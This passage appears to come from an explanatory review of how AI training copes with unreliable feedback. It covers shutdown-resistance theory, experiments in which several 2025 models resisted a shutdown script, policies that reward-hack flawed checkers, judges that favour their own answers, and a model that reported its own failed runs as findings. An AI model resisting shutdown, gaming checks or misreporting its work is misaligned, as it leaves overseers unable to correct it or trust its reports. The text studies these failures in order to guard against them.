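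A system without such errors may still stop deferring once it has learned enough. The article *updated deference* on the forum LessWrong calls this the problem of fully updated deference. Suppose people want to shut down an AI system because they know something about its true goal that it does not. The system can do better than obey by continuing to run, learning what they know, and then pursuing the goal itself. Once it expects to learn nothing more, it averages over any remaining uncertainty and acts as if its goal were fixed. A capable system could foresee this and resist shutdown from the start.

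This is dangerous if the system learns the wrong goal. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) describes a hypothetical AI that is certain people want the universe filled with paperclips but unsure of the color. It would ask for their favorite color and ignore every objection that wasn't about color. If designers tried to fix this by making the system believe that human behavior reveals nothing more about the goal, it would have no reason to think that people could pursue the goal better than it could, and so no reason to let them take over.

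The same article includes replies from Stuart Russell, a coauthor of the off-switch paper, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a critic of the approach. Russell objects that the paperclip AI must have started with a prior that gave the true goal zero probability. He argues that with a broader prior, it would act cautiously and keep asking permission. He adds that a slightly wrong goal could be harmless, since people would do very well under an AI that gave them 99.9% of the achievable benefit. Yudkowsky answers that a system stops investigating when it expects no more useful evidence, which can happen long before it is certain. He also expects any learning rule that people can currently write down to settle on a goal far from human values.

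According to Astral Codex Ten, the central question is whether the system could end up with a wrong model that nobody can correct. The misspecification results described earlier show that it could, but they don't show that the result would be as bad as Yudkowsky expects. Russell's near miss is harmless by definition, but designers would still need a way to know that their system had come that close.

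Even a correct goal may not be enough to make an AI system defer to people. Clark (2026) argues in *The Veto Variable* that a system aiming at human welfare has no reason to destroy humanity, but if it treats its goal as settled, it can still gain by making people less likely to overrule it.

### Making correction binding

Another approach requires the system to defer whatever its beliefs about the person. In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi (2025) replaces the single reward with five scores: waiting for permission, keeping the off switch working, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects, and doing the task. These are weighted so that no task reward can make up for failing to wait. In the off-switch game, the system therefore always waits, even for a person who often errs or has less information than the system.

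By the earlier formula, if the robot is right 90% of the time and the person is wrong 40% of the time, always asking earns 5 and acting alone earns 8. But suppose the robot estimates its accuracy at 99% when it is really 60%, and the person errs 10% of the time. The robot will calculate that it should act without asking, which earns 2, while asking would earn 5. A binding rule to ask is worthwhile if overconfident robots are a bigger problem than unreliable people. The robot can't judge this from its own confidence, because that confidence may be mistaken.

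Binding deference can also leave people worse off than doing nothing. If the action has a 60% chance of being good and the person is wrong 70% of the time, always asking the person loses 1 on average. Nayebi proves that a system can accept correction and still do harm on average. His guarantee of a net benefit depends on a reliable person, because it assumes that the person always stops an action that looks worse than shutdown given what they know. It also assumes that shutdown itself does no harm on average. The five scores also have to be learned, and the bound on the probability of failure grows with the errors in them.

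Two other proposals also avoid relying on uncertainty about human preferences. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) points out that the off-switch result applies only to a system that already tries to maximize human utility, and offers a way to modify any goal so that the system accepts changes to that goal. *The Oversight Game* (2025) studies when a system should use limited human oversight. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, argues that technical solutions can greatly reduce performance and that the case for catastrophic shutdown failures needs more evidence.

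### Current language models

These theories describe an agent that assigns probabilities to possible rewards and chooses the action with the highest expected value. Developers do not build current language models this way. Even if they use an ensemble to estimate uncertainty during training, the finished model does not use the ensemble to decide whether to obey. Neth notes that nothing in the transformer, the standard architecture for language models, obviously corresponds to such a decision rule. Nayebi adds that RLHF combines all norms into one learned score, so nothing guarantees that obedience will take priority when it conflicts with the task. Russell replies that future systems may combine deep learning with parts that designers can program directly.

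Experiments on whether language models accept shutdown don't directly test the theory. Thorstad describes one in which Schlatter and colleagues gave 13 models math problems and warned them partway through that requesting the next problem would trigger a shutdown script. Three models from 2025 (OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, and xAI's Grok 4) resisted shutdown 88% to 95% of the time. An instruction to allow shutdown reduced this to 2% for o3, 0% for GPT-5 and 72% for Grok 4. When a team at Google DeepMind told three leading models exactly how to comply, none of them resisted. Thorstad therefore doubts that the original results show much resistance to clear, well-explained requests. These experiments varied the instructions but not the reliability of the person giving them, so they can't show whether a model would defer less to someone who is often wrong.

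## Making the feedback itself more reliable

The methods described so far try to learn better from the labels as they are. Developers can also change how the labels are produced, as OpenAI did when it added lines to the robot-hand video. *Scalable Oversight by Accounting for Unreliable Feedback* lists three broader proposals: asking annotators only questions they can easily answer, giving them an AI assistant, and relying mainly on feedback from AI models. The paper says it is unclear how practical these are. When a program can check the result, developers can use that check instead of human or AI judgments.

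### Changing the question

An annotator who sees no difference between two answers but has to pick one will choose roughly at random. A tie option keeps these guesses out of the data, but its effect depends on how the learner handles ties. *ResponseRank* (2025), which trains reward models on the strength of preferences, found that 26% of the judgments in its version of MultiPref were ties, and dropped them. Suppose 44 of 100 people choose A, 30 choose B and 26 call it a tie. Counting each tie as half a vote for each answer, as the 2017 method did, puts A at 57% and the reward gap at 0.28. Dropping the ties puts A at 59% and the gap at 0.38, about a third larger.

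A "can't tell" option lets people with no view say so. Ghafouri and colleagues report that survey answers shift dramatically when researchers add an "I don't know" option, so some people who had to choose without it probably had no opinion. But annotators paid per comparison can use the option to skip difficult ones.

Asking people how strongly they prefer an answer could help when most slightly prefer A but a few value B far more. But ratings can contradict choices instead of just making them more precise. Ghafouri and colleagues cite experiments in which people chose A over B and then gave B the higher number.

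Asking about helpfulness and safety separately raised agreement by about 5 to 7 points in *Safe RLHF*, but someone then has to decide how much each criterion counts. Repeating some questions helps separate random errors from differences in taste, though each repeat requires one extra label.

Few controlled studies compare such designs. Lambert calls interface design more of an art than a science, because the effects of small changes are not well studied. *Intuitionistic Fuzzy Sets for Large Language Model Data Annotation* (2025) reports that annotators worked faster and agreed more when they used sliders to record their uncertainty, though higher agreement alone does not show that the labels became more accurate.

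### Teaching people to choose as the learner assumes

When the learner's model of annotators is wrong, researchers usually try to improve the model. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) instead tried to get people to choose in ways that match the model, without changing what they want.

In their driving game, a vehicle loses 1 point per move, gains 1 per coin, and gains 50 for reaching the goal. Under the usual model, people compare the points earned within each clip, called the partial return. Under a rival model, they compare regret, which is how far each clip falls short of the best possible play. Suppose the vehicle starts six moves from the goal. In clip A it moves three squares away and collects three coins, and in clip B it moves three squares closer and collects none.

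| Clip | Points in the clip | Best possible points afterward | Total | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 41 | 41 | 3 |
| B | −3 | 47 | 44 | 0 |

With β at 1, the partial-return model predicts that people choose A 95% of the time, while the regret model predicts that they choose B 95% of the time. A learner that assumes the wrong model will misinterpret even careful, error-free choices.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues taught participants the scoring rules of a driving task, so the true reward was known, and randomly assigned them to groups of about 40. Participants who were shown either the partial return or the regret of each clip made choices that better fit the preference model based on that quantity, and the rewards learned from those choices led to near-optimal driving more often. People's choices can therefore be steered, but this method isn't practical because calculating either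 quantity requires the true reward.

The researchers next taught people, ten per group, to work out either regret or partial return themselves. Their choices again moved toward the intended model. Rewards learned from the regret group's choices led to better driving than those from an untrained group, but rewards from the partial-return group did comparatively poorly, so a closer fit between people and the model doesn't guarantee a better reward.

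After training on the driving game, participants judged clips from a different game. The partial-return training still affected their judgments, but the regret training did not. Regret is harder to calculate, and people trained on it reported more trouble concentrating. Rewording the question takes much less effort than training, but it had a significant effect only for some models in some settings.

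These results matter most for tasks with many steps. Chatbot training usually treats a whole reply as one step, which largely removes the difference between the models. Real annotators also have to work out what they want, whereas these participants had learned a scoring rule.

### AI-written critiques

An annotator who misses an error may still be able to confirm it once someone points it out. In 2022, William Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI trained language models to critique answers. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny et al., 2024) applied the idea to code from ChatGPT's training data.

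*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* used RLHF to train a critic model, CriticGPT, on contractors' rankings of code critiques. The contractors had first inserted subtle bugs into the code and described each one, so they could easily see whether a critique had found the bug. Raters also agreed with each other more when they had a description of the bug.

On code with naturally occurring errors, contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones 63% of the time. CriticGPT also caught many more of the inserted bugs than human reviewers. These reviewers had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each critique, so extra time alone would probably not have closed the gap. McAleese and colleagues think the reviewers caught fewer bugs mainly because they wrote fewer comments and sometimes didn't know the software libraries involved.

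Another test used answers that an annotator had rated "flawless", most of which were not code. When CriticGPT flagged a problem, a second person reviewed the answer alongside the critique. In 24% of these cases, the reviewer agreed that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. Without critiques, a second person rated "flawless" answers that low only 6% of the time. This comparison probably overstates the benefit, because the 24% covers only answers that CriticGPT had flagged, and some reviewers may have accepted false criticism.

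CriticGPT reported nonexistent bugs and trivial problems much more often than people did. Critiques with more claims included more real bugs but also more nonexistent ones. People who edited CriticGPT's critiques wrote more thorough reviews than people working alone, and they reported fewer nonexistent bugs than CriticGPT did.

McAleese and colleagues did not train a coding model on labels made with the critics' help, so they could not show that this help improves a model's behavior. They warn that critics may remove some human biases while adding new, consistent ones. If the same false criticism persuades every annotator, a majority vote can't correct the error. In more recent experiments by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, an interface helped people find an agent's errors faster but did not meaningfully improve their accuracy.

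### AI judges and rubrics

A language model can also replace the annotator and judge answers by written principles or a rubric. It doesn't get tired, and it costs far less. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) had two models score 2,000 answers for $77.81 and estimated that human labels would have cost $5,000 to $7,500.

The wording of the task matters for AI annotators too. *AIR* (2025) trained models on AI labels collected in several ways. The models did better on all five benchmarks when the annotator model was asked to score one answer at a time with a basic prompt than when it was asked to score answers in pairs.

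Self-preference, a judge's tendency to favor its own answers, is hard to measure because a strong model's answers may be better. Yang and colleagues therefore used only pairs of answers that two scoring models had rated within a quarter of a point of each other on a 10-point scale. Each of 20 other models compared its own answers with other models' answers, in both orders. LongCat-Flash-Chat chose its own answer both times in 74% of pairs, compared with a baseline of 43% for pairs written by other models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 disfavored its own answers, with figures of 19% and 42%. Eight models significantly favored their own answers and nine significantly disfavored them.

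Some apparent self-preference is just poor judgment. A model that gets a hard problem wrong will probably also misjudge other answers to it. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) allowed for this by comparing judges with models of similar ability. On a mathematics test, nearly all the measured self-preference disappeared, but on a multiple-choice knowledge test, 7 of 11 models still significantly favored their own answers.

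How much AI judges favor their own models also varies between tasks. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) found that medical AI judges ranked their own model's answers higher than other judges did, even with a rubric, though no physicians checked the answers. *CAREBench* (2026), a child-safety test, found no strong favoritism toward a judge's own model family. *Does a model's character affect how it judges other models?* (Garg, 2026) found that such favoritism was slight, but that training judges to have different characters changed their scores for identical stories.

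Yang and colleagues had each judge pick a winner separately for relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, then took the majority of the five verdicts. This reduced bias by an average of 31.5% in strongly biased judges. However, an answer that loses only on accuracy still wins four to one under this rule.

Adding more judges helps less than one might expect. In *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, Gupta and Joshi (2026) report that nine leading AI judges made such similar errors that together they were worth about two independent votes.

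A bad rubric can also make feedback unreliable, even when the judge applies it correctly. In one medical experiment in the survey, the share of newly credited criteria that a weak judge had credited wrongly rose from 39% to 65% during training. A stronger judge prevented this rise. But AI judges working without the rubric still preferred the starting model's answers to the trained model's on 78% of prompts, which suggests that the rubric had left out much of what makes an answer good.

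### Programs that check the answer

A program that compares an answer with a reference or runs code against tests isn't affected by flattery or a confident tone, but it makes other errors. Gupta and Joshi find that the direction of these errors depends on what the program checks and who built it.

| Checker | Common failure | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Rules for matching answers | Rejects correct answers | Of 226,000 rejected answers, 38.5% were correct, often with unexpected formatting or notation |
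| Software tests | Accept faulty programs | In 28.5% of sampled tasks from a coding benchmark, an automated attack found a wrong solution that passed |
| AI judge with a reference answer | Accepts wrong answers | On a mathematics test, one judge accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of correct ones |
| Proof checker | Certifies a valid proof of the wrong statement | The formal statement may not match the intended problem |

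Suppose a checker gives 1 point to each answer it accepts and 0 to the rest. If it accepts wrong answers at rate a and rejects correct ones at rate b, then

average reward of correct answers − average reward of wrong answers = (1 − b) − a = 1 − a − b

Common training methods compare each answer's reward with the average for the same prompt, so the difference in average reward between correct and wrong answers determines how much the policy can learn. If a grader rejects correct answers and accepts wrong ones at the same rate ε, this difference is 1 − 2ε, the same factor as for flipped preference labels. It is 0.50 for the AI judge in the table and 0.90 for a rule-based checker in the same study, which rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones.

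Random errors mostly slow training down. One model's score on the mathematics test rose from 5% to 72% even though the rewards for 40% of questions were reversed. With no rewards reversed, it reached 76%. But another model's performance collapsed when 30% were reversed, which the formula does not predict.

Errors that the policy can learn to trigger are much more dangerous. In one experiment, researchers made a checker accept any answer containing the word "python". Accuracy after training was 0.6%, compared with 85.6% with a correct checker. When a similar trigger worked only half the time, the policy did not exploit it. Policies can also exploit errors that nobody planted. One AI judge tended to accept replies that began like reasoning, and after training against it, 94% of outputs consisted of "Thought Process:". A low error rate before training is therefore little reassurance, because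 a rare error can become common once the policy finds it.

Rejecting correct answers usually does less harm than accepting wrong ones, though it can still lower final accuracy. Policies sometimes learn to avoid these rejections. When researchers made a checker reject correct answers written in English, the policy learned to answer in Chinese.

Each remedy has limits. When a small language model rechecked the answers that rules had rejected, results improved by 2.6 to 2.8 points, but each training step was 6% slower. Retraining a judge on phrases that had fooled it prevented eight collapses, but a new search found phrases that still fooled the retrained judges 9% to 31% of the time. In the experiments with planted triggers, preventing collapse required a fully reliable checker at every second training step.

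The evidence comes from a narrow set of models and tasks. Of the 46 studies in the survey that trained a policy, 44 used one of the Qwen models, and most tasks were mathematical. One Qwen model gained 21 points on the mathematics test when its rewards were random, and researchers still disagree about why. A higher score after training is therefore weak evidence that a checker is good enough.

### Where human judgment is still needed

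None of these changes removes every kind of error, and most of them introduce new ones.

| Change | Errors it can reduce | Errors that remain or appear |
|---|---|---|
| Better questions and training | Forced guesses, confusion about criteria | Shared biases, facts that annotators can't see, fatigue from longer tasks |
| AI-written critiques | Overlooked errors | Invented errors that mislead many annotators in the same way |
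| AI judges | Fatigue and careless slips | The judge's own biases, gaps in the rubric |
| Automatic checks | The influence of tone and flattery | Wrong reference answers, weak tests, anything that nobody tests for |

With AI judges and automatic checks, people write the rubric, the reference answer or the tests instead of comparing answers. A mistake in any of these affects every answer graded with it, but people can correct it in one place if they notice it.

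How far this can go depends on the task. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) tested AI models on the regular work of the research group Epoch AI. The models did better on clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than on open-ended ones that require judgment. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on output length too low, so 22% of runs returned no answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. A check that the experiment had run and produced a report would have missed this mistake. By contrast, Epoch has partly automated the production of basic charts, because a model usually gets them right on the first try. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) later tested six models, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

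For questions of taste or contested values, people have to decide whose preferences count before they can write a rubric that reflects that decision.

Where correct answers exist, a limited amount of outside checking can help a lot if the problems to check are chosen well. Gupta and Joshi describe a study of models that treated their own most common answer as correct, a method that often ends in collapse. Supplying correct labels for 20% of the problems prevented collapse when the researchers chose the problems deliberately, but not when they picked them at random.
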